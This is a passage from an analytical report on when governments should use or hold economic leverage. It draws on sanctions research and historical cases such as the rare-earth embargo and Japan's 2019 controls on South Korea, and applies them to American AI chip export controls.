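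Passive wear has a fixed rate in both models, but a target's preparations depend on how it expects the government to behave. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) provides a way to study this. It defines a coercer's power as the largest cost the target would accept to avoid the threatened punishment. In the first model, Washington's power starts at 80 units.

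In one model, the damage an export ban does to its target is proportional to ln[1/(1 − Ω)]/(σ − 1). Here Ω is the share of the target's spending that goes on the goods it would lose, and σ, which must be greater than 1, measures how easily it can replace them. A target can weaken the threat by buying less from the coercer, which lowers Ω, or by developing better substitutes, which raises σ. If σ rises from 2 to 3, the damage halves even if Ω stays the same.

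In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton and colleagues ask how much of this preparation a government would choose. In their basic model, governments first set taxes, subsidies and restrictions for their own companies. A dominant country then threatens to cut off foreign companies unless they meet its demands. Finally, the companies decide whether to accept, and production takes place. Their example is financial services, which become more useful as more companies use them.

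At the second stage the dominant country demands as much as it can, so a company that accepts ends up no better off than if it had refused. The company's government can foresee this, and it can help its companies only by improving what they would have after refusing. It therefore subsidizes a domestic alternative and blocks the dominant country's service. In the basic model every government does this, and the dominant country loses all its power.

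An example with invented numbers shows why. A country earns 100 units if it relies on a foreign service. Its own alternative would earn 70 if the country used it all the time, but only 60 if the country neglected it in favour of the foreign service. If the country relies on the foreign service, the foreign government can demand up to 40 units and leave it with 60. The country does better by developing its own alternative and keeping 70, and the foreign government then gets nothing.

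Now suppose the foreign government can bind itself never to demand more than 10 units. The country stays with the foreign service because it keeps 90, and the foreign government gets 10. Clayton and colleagues similarly prove that, in their model, a dominant country gains by committing to take only a small enough share of the benefits its service provides. Other countries gain too, although they still discourage use of the service a little.

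They suggest that this is part of what a powerful country gets from international organizations such as the World Trade Organization, whose rules limit its own behaviour. Congress could pass a law allowing new cut-offs of AI chips only for a short list of safety demands, such as inspections or a limit on training. A president's statement would be less binding, because the president could reverse it the next day.

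The argument applies best to countries that would keep buying American chips if they felt safe doing so. Chips resemble financial services in some ways, since Nvidia's software becomes more useful as more developers learn it. But Beijing wanted its own chip industry before the controls began, partly for military and economic reasons that American restraint would not remove. Restraint would therefore probably do more to keep buyers in the Gulf, India or Europe than to slow Huawei.

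Clayton and colleagues describe a complete break as an extreme result, but their model shows that a government should not treat passive wear as fixed. If frequent threats over unrelated matters raise passive wear from 0.2 to 0.4, the last useful date in the first model moves from 3.5 years away to 1.7 years away.

### Repeated use, retaliation and other complications

The second model assumes that leverage works only once, but many measures can work again. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) studies when to exploit a secret weakness in an opponent's computers. The attacker knows this year's stakes but not later ones. The paper defines persistence as the chance that the weakness will still be there next year if the attacker leaves it alone, and stealth as the chance if the attacker uses it.

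In one example, the stakes each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, and a payoff next year is worth 90% as much as one today. With persistence of 80% and stealth of 40%, the attacker should act whenever the stakes are at least 3. If stealth is also 80%, the attacker should act every year, because using the weakness reduces its future value no more than waiting does. The attacker should also act every year if persistence is only 10% and stealth is 5%, because the weakness will probably disappear anyway.

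Rare crises make patience more valuable. If the stakes are instead 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, an attacker with persistence of 80% and stealth of 40% should wait for stakes of at least 8. By the same reasoning, Axelrod and Iliev argue that China used long-lasting leverage too early when it halted rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010 in a dispute over a detained fishing captain.

Under their model, early use is better for the ban on EUV lithography machines, since using it has probably made American leverage last longer. Waiting is better for a measure that would stay effective in reserve but that a target could get round soon after its first use. The model fits trade only loosely, because a hidden weakness in software either survives or does not, while leverage over chips usually fades gradually.

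Repeated coercion also makes refusal more attractive. Suppose a supply relationship is worth 10 units a year to a target, and the supplier's government extracts concessions worth 6. A target that refuses and is cut off loses only 4 units a year. Clayton and colleagues conclude that such threats are partly self-defeating, because refusing also frees the target from future demands. The government can avoid this problem by offering a new benefit, such as technology or aid, in exchange for concessions, though this can be expensive. Washington could do this by offering chips that the target cannot currently buy.

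#### Retaliation

Neither model includes retaliation. Suppose a target that refuses Washington's demand also retaliates, and Washington loses 20 units as a result. In the second model, the 40% chance of refusal then lowers the value of acting today from 30 units to 22. Waiting is then worth 35(1 − h), so the break-even value of h rises only slightly, from 33% to 37%.

The change is larger if the target is also losing leverage. If retaliation would harm Washington by 20 units today but only 5 next year, because allied refineries will have opened by then, waiting is better for any h below 48%. A government should therefore compare how fast each side is losing leverage. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* also treats coercion as two-sided. In its model, the concession a country can extract depends on the politically painful shortages each side would suffer, how much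 they trade with each other, what third countries can supply and how strongly the target objects to yielding under pressure.

#### Unclear thresholds

Washington would not know exactly what inspections would cost the target. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be 30, 40 or 60 units. In the first model, the threat would then stop working after 4.9, 3.5 or 1.4 years. An official who used the average cost, about 43 units, would calculate 3 years, but there is a one-in-three chance that the threat would have stopped working before then.

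The chance of losing the opportunity is just as uncertain. Barnett expects no clear warning before governments lose the ability to restrain AI by controlling chips, so officials may not notice when h rises. The risk also accumulates, so a 20% chance of losing the opportunity each year becomes a 36% chance over two years. If acting too late would do much more harm than acting a little early, a government should plan around the earlier end of its estimates.

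#### Third parties

Suppliers in third countries can replace what the target loses, so using the leverage weakens it more. Other buyers who see a cut-off may also start to diversify their suppliers. If Washington expects to use the measure eventually, waiting only delays this reaction, so it matters more to whether Washington should act at all than to when.

Clayton and colleagues note that carrying out a threat against one target may also make a government more credible to others, even when the cut-off hurts its own economy. This credibility is worth little if Washington has only one important demand to make, and more if it expects to bargain with several states or developers.

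The choice of target also changes how much the target loses by conceding. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger argue in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026) that a coercer can exploit the gap between what a company loses by meeting a demand and what the coercer gains. Pressing the government instead gives up some of that advantage but can reach companies over which the coercer has little direct power. A cloud company might agree to report large training runs because it loses little by doing so, even if its government would see the same reports as a serious loss of secrecy. Washington could then get the reports from the company after its threat against the government had stopped working, unless the government forbade the company to comply.

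## What sanctions data show about threats, speed and duration

The calculations above used invented probabilities that a target would give in. Researchers have counted how often real targets gave in, using records of economic sanctions going back to 1914. Few of these cases resemble a dispute over AI, but they are the best evidence available on whether to threaten or impose, how long to persist and whether to tighten slowly.

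### How often sanctions succeed

The most widely quoted success rate for sanctions is 34%. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) calculated it in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* from 174 episodes between 1914 and 2000. They gave each episode two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender (the country applying the pressure) got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They counted an episode as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. An episode can therefore count as a success when the sender only partly achieved its goal and sanctions made a modest contribution. Ignoring the sanctions' contribution raises the rate to 54%.

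*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes a larger dataset, TIES, with 1,412 cases. In 567 of them, the sender only made a threat. *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025) introduces the latest release of that database, which has 1,547 cases but no threats. Its compilers may count each official document or press report as a new case, so a single dispute can produce several. They score each of the sender's goals separately. The New York Times (2022) reported that in an earlier release, senders had at least partly achieved about half of their goals and completely achieved about 35%.

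| Dataset | Period | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 1914–2000 | 174, including 11 threats | Goal at least partly achieved, with at least a modest contribution from sanctions | 34% |
| TIES, strict definition | 1945–2005 | 1,412, including 567 threats | Target gives in, wholly or partly | 27% of all cases; 38% of those with a known outcome |
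| TIES, broad definition | 1945–2005 | The same | Target gives in or negotiates a settlement | 41% of all cases; 56% of those with a known outcome |
| Global Sanctions Data Base | 1950–2023 | 1,547, with no threats | Goal at least partly achieved | About half, in an earlier release |

Much of the difference between these rates comes from definitions. In TIES alone, the rate doubles if researchers count negotiated settlements as successes and leave out cases with unknown outcomes. In a settlement, the sender usually gives something up too, as a government trading relief for inspections would expect to do.

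### Pape's recount

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) re-examined the 40 successes that Hufbauer and colleagues had counted among 115 cases in an earlier edition of their book. He accepted five. In 18 of the others, he argued, military force, the threat of it or a foreign-backed coup had decided the outcome. In eight, the target had made no real concession. Six were commercial disputes, such as arguments over compensation for seized property, and three were too unclear to judge. This cuts the success rate to about 4%, or 6% after dropping the cases he thought did not belong in the dataset.

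Two nuclear disputes that Pape examines are especially relevant to AI. In the mid-1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up reprocessing nuclear fuel, which can yield material for bombs. Pape counts South Korea as a success because it cancelled a planned reprocessing plant, although he calls the reasons for its decision "quite unclear". He counts Taiwan as a failure because it promised to stop and then carried on. A developer or state that promised to limit training could do the same if nobody inspected its data centres.

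Kimberly Ann Elliott replied in 1998 that she and her co-authors on the book had asked whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, not whether they caused it. Pape defended his conclusion in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. The third edition of the book counts Iraq, Panama and Haiti as failures for sanctions because military or covert action overwhelmed their effect, which partly answers his objection. But it still counts as a success a 1925 dispute in which Greece gave in to the League of Nations, although Pape says the League had rejected economic sanctions and threatened Greece with its navies instead.

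Elliott's standard suits a government that plans to combine sanctions with other kinds of pressure. A government that hopes to win inspections by cutting off chips, with no military threat behind it, should take Pape's count more seriously. But Pape's count used a dataset that contained very few threats, so his low success rate mostly describes sanctions that governments imposed. Two of the five successes he accepted, South Korea and a 1987 dispute with El Salvador over three prisoners, ended without the United States imposing anything.

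### Do threats succeed more often than imposed sanctions?

Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, counted how often the target made significant concessions in 195 US sanctions disputes over trade barriers, labour standards or environmental rules. He chose these disputes because threats were easiest to find there, since US procedures generally make officials state them openly.

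| Subject of dispute | Success when the dispute ended with a threat | Success when the United States imposed sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Labour standards | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 |
| Environmental rules | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| All | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |

Other datasets show the same pattern. Nine of the 11 threats that Hufbauer and colleagues studied succeeded. In TIES, under the broad definition and counting unknown outcomes as failures, senders succeeded in 262 of the 567 cases that ended with a threat (46%) and 314 of the 845 in which they imposed sanctions (37%).

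These comparisons, however, make threats look more effective than they are. When a threat fails and the sender goes on to impose sanctions, the case is counted under sanctions rather than as a failed threat. If American officials made a threat in all 195 of Drezner's disputes, 90 of those threats (46%) worked without sanctions. That is barely better than the 42% success rate of the sanctions they imposed.

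The same correction makes a bigger difference in TIES. According to Game Theory 101's *The TIES Database*, senders did not impose sanctions in almost half the cases where they had threatened them. That implies roughly 1,200 threats, of which 262, or about 22%, worked on their own. So threats in general do not clearly work more often than imposed sanctions.

A threat can still be the better first move, because it is cheaper and the sender can impose the measure later if the threat fails. In the disputes Drezner studied, 78% of successes came before the United States imposed anything. Threats are also far more effective when the threatened costs are severe, according to a 2013 analysis of TIES by Bapat and colleagues, cited in *Using the Carrot as the Stick*.

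### Why imposed sanctions are a sample of hard cases

A target that believes the threat and would rather concede than suffer a cut-off should concede before the cut-off begins. Because of this selection effect, the targets that end up under sanctions are mostly the ones that were hardest to coerce.

Suppose a government threatens 100 targets, and 60 of them would lose more from a cut-off than from conceding. Fifty of the 60 believe the threat and give in. The government then cuts off the other 50 targets, and the remaining ten of the 60 give in once they see the threat was serious. A researcher who studied only the imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 20% (10 of 50), although the government's leverage had worked on 60 of the 100 targets.

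Stronger leverage can make imposed sanctions look less effective. If 80 of 100 targets were vulnerable and 78 of those gave in to the threat, the government would sanction only the remaining 22. Two of them would yield, a success rate of 9%. So when imposed sanctions rarely succeed, the leverage may be weak, or almost all the targets willing to yield may have already done so when threatened.

The record of threats also has selection problems. Drezner points out that a sender may never make threats it expects to fail, which raises the success rate of those it does make. Hufbauer and colleagues call their own threat cases "easy victories" over targets that were probably ready to change course anyway. The high success rate of past threats therefore does not mean that a government could use a threat to win a dispute it is losing with sanctions.

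Some targets give in so early that nobody has to threaten them individually. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) found this pattern in the spread of nuclear weapons. In the late 1970s the United States passed laws that made sanctions a credible threat against countries seeking the bomb. Since then, countries that depended heavily on the United States have become less likely to start a nuclear programme. Sanctions have mostly failed to stop programmes already under way, because the countries that went ahead were mainly those with little to lose.

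Morgan and colleagues deliberately leave this kind of success out of TIES. They include a standing legal threat only when it becomes relevant to a particular country, because otherwise they would credit American law with deterring every country that never wanted a bomb. Miller had to look for the effect in the number of new programmes instead. That method also has a weakness, because treaties, promises of American protection and other factors discouraged countries from starting programmes too.

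Imposing sanctions on one country may also deter others. Hufbauer and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Petrescu, which found that sanctions against parties to military conflicts modestly discouraged countries in a similar position from entering new conflicts over the next five years. A researcher judging only whether the original target gave in would miss this effect.

The closest AI equivalent to the nuclear laws would be a standing rule that cuts off chips to any country whose developers exceed an agreed training limit. Miller's findings suggest that the rule would work best on countries that rely on American chips and have not yet begun training above the limit. It would probably do less to stop a country that already had a large programme and its own chip industry.

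### Do sanctions that work do so early?

Successful sanctions are usually shorter than failed ones. In Hufbauer and colleagues' data, successes lasted 4.4 years on average and failures 8.4. In Pape's recount, the cases he classed as successful or unclear took an average of 14 months, while those decided by force took 30. He concluded that when sanctions work, they work fairly quickly.

Those averages are weaker evidence than they look. A sanction that succeeds usually ends, while one that fails can continue until the sender admits defeat. Failed sanctions would therefore last longer even if the pressure never weakened.

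A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose every target has a 5% chance of giving in at the end of each year, and every sender gives up after eight years. About 34% of the sanctions would succeed, after an average of 4.2 years, and the rest would fail after eight. These figures nearly match the real ones, even though the eighth year of pressure in this example is as effective as the first.

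To find out whether pressure fades, researchers would need to take the targets still holding out at the start of each year and measure what share gave in during that year. If that share fell over time, the case for acting early would be much stronger. Even then, some of the decline would come from selection, because the weakest targets give in first and leave the more stubborn ones.

Hufbauer and colleagues find that sanctions lasted more than 13 years on average when another major power helped the target, and under six years otherwise. They acknowledge that cause and effect run both ways, since such help makes sanctions less likely to succeed, but long sanctions also give a rival power more time to step in. Third countries can fill a large gap in trade, as they did for Russia after 2022. Yalcin and colleagues estimate that Russia's trade with India, China and Turkey grew by more than ordinary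 trade diversion would explain.

TIES gives much shorter durations, with half of all cases ending within a year and 95% within nine years. It includes threats and minor trade disputes, which tend to end quickly, and it excludes ongoing cases from the average. If a sender makes a threat and never mentions it again, the coders record the case as ending one year after the last news report, regardless of what the two governments were doing in private.

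The time sanctions take to work also depends on the demand. Hufbauer and colleagues found that successful efforts to weaken a rival's military took 6.2 years on average, compared with 3.5 years for modest changes in policy. A government seeking a limit on AI training should not assume after one year that its pressure has failed. But six years may be too long to wait, since AI could change radically in that time.

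### Does sudden pressure beat gradual pressure?

Hufbauer and colleagues, like Fishman, advise against tightening sanctions slowly, and tell senders to "slam the hammer" instead. They argue that gradual pressure gives the target time to adapt and lets its government rally its people, while support for the sanctions fades in the sender's country.

Their data show that bigger sanctions tend to succeed more often. Excluding Iraq, whose losses were extreme, successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3% of its national income, and failed ones cost 1.6%. Senders that restricted finance, exports and imports together succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 25% for those that restricted trade alone. After correcting the cases, Pape found no significant link between economic loss and success, but he had so few successes left that his test was unlikely to detect one.

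These figures don't show whether the speed of sanctions matters, because a sender can reach the same total pressure in a week or over three years. Testing the effect of speed would require similar disputes in which senders applied equal pressure at different speeds. Individual cases don't settle the question either. The sanctions on Panama in the late 1980s were gradual and full of exemptions, and they failed to remove Manuel Noriega. The 1990 embargo on Iraq was sudden and nearly total, but it still took a war to get Iraq out of Kuwait.

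The environmental disputes in Drezner's study weakly support starting with strong sanctions. Many targets that had ignored a threat changed their behaviour within days of the United States imposing sanctions, apparently because they had thought it was bluffing. The first measure mattered to them mainly because it showed that the threat was real, so a small measure might have worked as well, as long as the target believed that more would follow.

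A sender that moves quickly may also have to act without allies. In TIES, under the strict definition and among cases with a known outcome, sanctions by several countries together succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 31% for sanctions by one country. Hufbauer and colleagues find no such advantage overall, but when the sender wants a major change, they find more international cooperation in the successful cases. They also warn that building a coalition takes time and that its members may weaken the sanctions to reach agreement.

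With chip controls, Washington would probably gain more from getting the Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese governments to agree than from acting a few months sooner. It could negotiate with them privately to avoid warning Chinese buyers, then impose all the controls at once.

### How far the results apply to AI

Most of the cases involve lower stakes than a limit on frontier AI would. Nearly half of those in TIES are purely trade disputes, and Game Theory 101 estimates that only about a quarter concern security. Pape thinks trade disputes reveal little about whether sanctions can win major political concessions, because a government in a trade dispute mostly considers which choice would make it richer. Drezner replies that higher stakes would make both threats and imposed sanctions fail more often, without changing which of the two works better. That is a fair defence of his comparison,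 but a government dealing with China also needs to know how much more often threats and sanctions fail when the stakes are higher.

Sanctions have a poor record against hostile countries. Hufbauer and colleagues found that they succeeded 19% of the time when the two countries had been hostile, compared with 46% when they had been on cordial terms. Only nine attempts against hostile targets succeeded, and seven of those involved military force or the threat of it. When the sender wanted a major policy change from an autocracy, the success rate was 9%. The typical sender's economy was about 105 times the size of the target's, while the American economy is less than twice the size of China's. Relative size made little difference within a wide range in their data, but few of the cases involved a target so close to the sender's size.

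In *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (1998), Drezner argues that adversaries hold out because governments consider future disputes as well as the immediate cost of sanctions. When they expect many more disputes, a sender is more willing to use sanctions, but a target is more afraid that conceding now will leave it weaker next time. His theory predicts that sanctions between adversaries will often end in deadlock, especially when the demand is hard to divide.

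A one-sided limit on Chinese training would produce this fear, because Beijing would expect a stronger United States to make further demands. China's position would weaken less under a limit that bound both countries, or under a concession that reveals little and leaves capabilities alone, such as testing models before release to see whether they could help someone make biological weapons. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions with modest demands succeeded 51% of the time, but only 13% of the time when the target was hostile.

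The data are more encouraging for pressure on friendly governments, such as those that host data centres for foreign developers. They provide almost no evidence about pressure on companies, because the targets in all three datasets are mainly countries. Unlike a country, a developer has no army or tax revenue, but it may be able to sue the government or move some of its work abroad.

AI also differs from most earlier cases because the chips being withheld keep improving. A country that loses its chip supplier may replace every chip it lost and still fall behind rivals that are buying better ones, whereas a country that loses its oil supplier needs roughly the same oil next year. That could keep the pressure on for longer than past sanctions suggest. But better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model, so how long a chip control stays useful depends more on when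 the target could train such a model than on how long past sanctions took.

The low success rate against adversaries changes the earlier result from the model with retaliation. There, acting today was worth 22 units to Washington if the target had a 60% chance of yielding. If that chance is only 20%, close to the historical rate for hostile targets, acting today is worth −6 units. Washington would need at least a 29% chance of the target yielding to break even.

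## Historical cases of leverage used, held and lost

Success rates don't show how leverage wears out over the years, or what a government would have gained by holding the leverage it used or using the leverage it held. This section examines both questions through five cases in which a government or an alliance controlled something its target badly needed and either used that control or held it in reserve.

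### The American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

Only the United States had atomic bombs between August 1945 and August 1949, and it was secretly trying to corner the world's supply of high-grade uranium. It wanted international control of atomic energy in return for eventually giving up its bombs. President Truman sent Bernard Baruch, a financier, to negotiate this at the United Nations. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch proposed in June 1946 that an international authority should own the facilities and materials needed to make atomic weapons. He also wanted "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto.

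The order of the steps in the Baruch Plan favoured Washington. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the plan began with a survey of Soviet resources and required nothing comparable from the United States at that stage. Washington could have learned how much uranium the Soviet Union had and then walked away. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that Moscow had only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, and that the plan asked it to show both at once. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse, a ban on atomic weapons first and controls afterwards. The Baruch Plan had failed by early 1947.

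Washington otherwise held its leverage back. Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that Truman never explicitly threatened the Soviet Union with the bomb. Truman came closest in July 1948, when he sent B-29 bombers to Europe during the Berlin crisis, but those aircraft could not carry atomic bombs.

This restraint did not slow Soviet adaptation. Stalin ordered a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima. He also adopted a policy he called "tenacity and steadfastness", because he feared that any compromise would invite more pressure. Holloway thinks the bomb made Soviet leaders more cautious about war but less willing to make concessions. The first Soviet test, on 29 August 1949, came 20 months behind the Soviet schedule but several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable.

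Many American officials expected to have the bomb to themselves for much longer than they did, and to stay ahead in any race that followed. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the American bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union had only low-grade uranium and would need a "revolution in extraction techniques" to use it quickly. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that this confidence weakened support for international control.

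#### The calls to exploit the monopoly

*Historical Trends on Preemption* names the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill among those whose reasoning pointed towards preventive war while only the United States had the bomb. Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war also became widespread among American military planners, but they were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a strong American ideal.

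The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), a study of American strategy from 1949 to 1954, that officials worried constantly about the day when the Soviet Union could devastate the United States, and that this worry affected how much risk they would take. An H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable describes his wider argument that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger in the Cold War than many scholars believe. In 1953 President Eisenhower wondered, in a memorandum to his secretary of state, whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best available moment. His administration formally rejected preventive war the following year.

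Trachtenberg's study also complicates the idea, held by some officials, that American leverage would run out once the Soviet Union had the bomb, which it tested in 1949. The United States felt too weak to take many risks in 1950 and early 1951, then became more assertive as rearmament increased its lead. Its stockpile had grown from nine bombs in 1946 to 170 in 1949 and about 300 by mid-1950, so even without a monopoly it could do the Soviet Union far more damage than before.

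The United States had little force to back an ultimatum in 1946. It had only about 30 aircraft that could deliver its nine bombs, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. Even in May 1949, a military committee concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Bombing might have delayed the Soviet programme, but it would have meant a European war and would not have produced the lasting inspections that Baruch was asking for.

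Soviet cables published in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. He may only have wanted to look reasonable, and Gromyko said four decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would have failed however well Washington had run them, because Stalin would have seen any monitoring open enough to reassure the Americans as a threat to his state's survival. That seems right, but Washington could have tested Stalin's offer by proposing a fairer plan, in which both sides opened their facilities at the same time, and it never did.

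### The American soybean embargo, 1973

In the early 1970s the United States supplied about nine-tenths of Japan's imported soybeans, which Japan used for tofu, soy sauce, cooking oil and animal feed. On 27 June 1973 the Nixon administration suddenly stopped soybean exports. Prices had roughly tripled in a year, partly because the Peruvian anchovy catch had collapsed and farmers needed soybean meal to replace fishmeal. Within a week the administration replaced the ban with licenses that let exporters deliver half of the soybeans they had already contracted to sell, and it ended the controls that autumn.

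The administration wanted lower food prices at home and asked nothing of Japan. That made the embargo more worrying for Japan, because a country can avoid a sanction by giving in, but Japan could not have prevented a shortage in Peru or inflation in the United States.

Japan adapted slowly, mostly by helping to finance farming in Brazil. Prime Minister Kakuei Tanaka discussed agricultural cooperation there in 1974, and from 1979 to 2001 the two countries ran a joint programme to finance farming in the Cerrado, a vast savanna with acidic soil. Brazil's soybean harvest rose from about 5 million tonnes in 1973 to 15 million in 1980, and in the 2010s Brazil overtook the United States as the world's largest soybean exporter.

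The embargo only partly explains the growth of Brazilian soybean farming. Brazilian farmers were already planting more soybeans before 1973, high world prices would have attracted investors anyway, and Brazil's own agricultural scientists did much of the breeding that adapted the plants to the tropics. Japan also continued to buy most of its soybeans from the United States, so its import share would suggest that the embargo did little harm.

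The larger loss came from a customer that had no part in the original dispute. When China put tariffs on American soybeans in 2018, it could buy replacements from Brazil, whose soybean industry had grown partly because another buyer had wanted a more secure supply. An estimate of how much using leverage weakens it would miss this loss if it covered only the target.

If Washington had left exports alone, American shoppers would have faced high prices for perhaps three more months, until the new harvest arrived. Washington could have helped them in other ways, such as temporary food subsidies. This is the clearest mistake of the five, since the United States alarmed an ally and gained nothing that would have lasted beyond the autumn. A rule that reserved scarce AI chips for American buyers would have the same flaw. Foreign developers would learn that they could lose their supply at any time,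 whatever safety commitments they made.

### China and rare earths, 2010

On 7 September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coastguard vessels near the Senkaku islands, which China claims and calls the Diaoyu. Japan detained the captain. About two weeks later, traders reported that Chinese customs officials had stopped shipments of rare earths to Japan. China then produced around 97% of the world's rare earths and supplied about 90% of Japan's rare earth imports.

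Beijing wanted the captain released but denied that there was an embargo. Japan released him on 24 September, within days of the first reports of one. Beijing had also suspended high-level contacts and detained four Japanese citizens, so nobody can tell how much the reported embargo contributed to his release. Some researchers have questioned whether Japan's import figures show a distinct embargo at all. By most accounts, normal shipments resumed only in November, almost two months after Japan released the captain. That delay would give a future target less reason to comply quickly.

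Beijing had already cut its export quotas for all countries in July, reducing the year's total by about 40%. Prices rose steeply, and buyers everywhere began looking for other sources.

#### Why the pressure faded

The political scientist Eugene Gholz traced the market's reaction in *Rare Earth Elements and National Security*, a 2014 report for the Council on Foreign Relations. Companies got round the quotas by smuggling and by exporting lightly processed alloys that the rules did not cover. Magnet makers reduced waste and used less dysprosium, an expensive rare earth that helps magnets work at high temperatures. Two mining companies, Lynas in Australia and Molycorp in California, were already developing new supplies when the crisis began. Gholz concluded that China's leverage had been fleeting even in seemingly ideal conditions.

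Gholz and Hughes (2021), in *Market structure and economic sanctions*, treat the same episode as close to a best case for economic pressure, given how much of the supply China controlled, but still find that companies adjusted in ways that kept the damage small. Estimates of harm based on a target's initial dependence can therefore be far too high. *Trade and industrial policy in supply chains* adds that the restrictions encouraged innovation in foreign industries that use rare earths. Its economic model suggests that such responses can be strong enough to leave those industries better off than before.

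In 2011 a Japanese state resources agency and the trading house Sojitz also agreed to provide Lynas with $250 million in return for long-term supplies. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell to roughly 60% by the end of the decade, but Japan remained almost completely dependent on China for some heavy rare earths, including dysprosium.

Some of the other adaptations did not last. Prices collapsed after 2011, and Molycorp filed for bankruptcy in 2015. Lynas survived the same slump partly because its Japanese lenders eased the terms of its loans. A company that invests because prices are high may give up when they fall, but a government paying for security has a reason to continue. As a result, China recovered some of its lost leverage, and its new controls in 2025 still caught the United States unprepared, as Just Security notes.

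Beijing would probably have had a better use for an embargo two years later. In September 2012 the Japanese government bought three of the disputed islands from their private owner, which mattered far more to China than the detention of one fishing captain. This supports Axelrod and Iliev's view that China acted too early. But saving the embargo would have preserved much less leverage than they imply, because the worldwide quota cut was already raising prices and giving Japan a reason to look for other suppliers. To keep its leverage for 2012, China would also have had to leave the quotas unchanged.

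### Japan's controls on South Korea, 2019

In July 2019 Japan tightened its export controls on three materials that South Korean electronics companies needed. Hydrogen fluoride etches and cleans silicon, photoresist is the light-sensitive coating that lets a lithography machine print a circuit, and fluorinated polyimide goes into flexible screens. Japanese exporters had been able to ship all three under general licences, but now needed approval for each contract, which could take about 90 days.

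Tokyo said it was worried about weak South Korean export controls. Most observers saw the measure as retaliation for a 2018 ruling in which South Korea's Supreme Court ordered a Japanese steelmaker to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War. Japan held that a 1965 treaty had settled such claims and wanted Seoul to deal with the ruling. This was difficult because the South Korean president could not order the court to reverse it.

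Japan continued to approve exports, and South Korea's chip factories did not have to shut down. But the scare led Seoul to fund research into materials, and Samsung and SK Hynix to test products from other suppliers. The results varied greatly between materials, judging by South Korean trade figures.

| Material | Japan's share of South Korean imports, 2018 | Share in 2022 | What stayed dependent |
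|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | About 42% | About 8% | Some of the purest grades; many raw materials came from China |
| Photoresist | About 93% | About 77% | Most of the advanced coatings used with EUV light |
| Fluorinated polyimide | About 45% | About 33% | Hard to judge, because the trade category is broad |

South Korean companies already knew how to make hydrogen fluoride, so they mainly had to purify it further and convince chipmakers that it was safe to use. A new photoresist is much harder to introduce because the manufacturer has to match a secret recipe to a particular machine and production process. Some of the photoresist that South Korea stopped buying from Japan came instead from a Belgian factory, which trade statistics recorded as a new supplier even though its Japanese parent company still controlled it.

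Japan won no concessions on forced labour for more than three and a half years, and the dispute nearly ended the two countries' agreement to share military intelligence. In March 2023 South Korea's new president, Yoon Suk Yeol, proposed that a South Korean foundation pay the victims, and Japan lifted the special controls on the three materials later that month. Yoon probably did this mainly to work more closely with Japan and the United States against North Korea. The controls gave Tokyo something to offer in return, but they had not forced him to act.

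If Japan had left the general licences in place, its companies would almost certainly have sold more hydrogen fluoride, and the legal dispute would have been no further from a solution. A complete cut-off would have put much more pressure on Seoul, but it would also have stopped factories that made much of the world's memory chips, including chips for Japanese companies, and might have wrecked relations with a neighbour Japan needed. The slower licences alarmed South Korean companies into changing suppliers without putting enough pressure on the government to make it concede.

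Photoresist is the closest of these examples to chipmaking equipment. It suggests that a product that is hard to make can remain useful as leverage even after a public scare, although three years is too short to tell for how long.

### Western sanctions on Russia

By late 2021, American intelligence agencies had concluded that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. The United States and the European Union used the warning to design sanctions to impose on the day of an invasion. The package would cut a major Russian bank off from the dollar, ban technology exports and target wealthy people close to President Putin. It left out oil and gas because Europe depended on Russian supplies and the United States was already struggling with inflation.

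#### The argument over acting first

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, wanted some of the sanctions imposed at once. At the Munich Security Conference on 19 February 2022, he asked what Western governments were waiting for and said Ukraine would not need their sanctions once the bombing had begun. Some US senators had tried to impose immediate sanctions on Nord Stream 2, a new gas pipeline from Russia to Germany. Secretary of State Antony Blinken answered such calls by saying that sanctions imposed before an invasion could no longer deter one.

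Blinken's logic was sound if Putin was still undecided, but Zelensky's was better if Putin had already made up his mind, because every week of normal trade then let Russia prepare. No one outside the Kremlin could be sure which was true. Russia invaded on 24 February despite the threat, and a month later President Biden told reporters that sanctions never deter, which was hard to reconcile with what his administration had been saying all winter.

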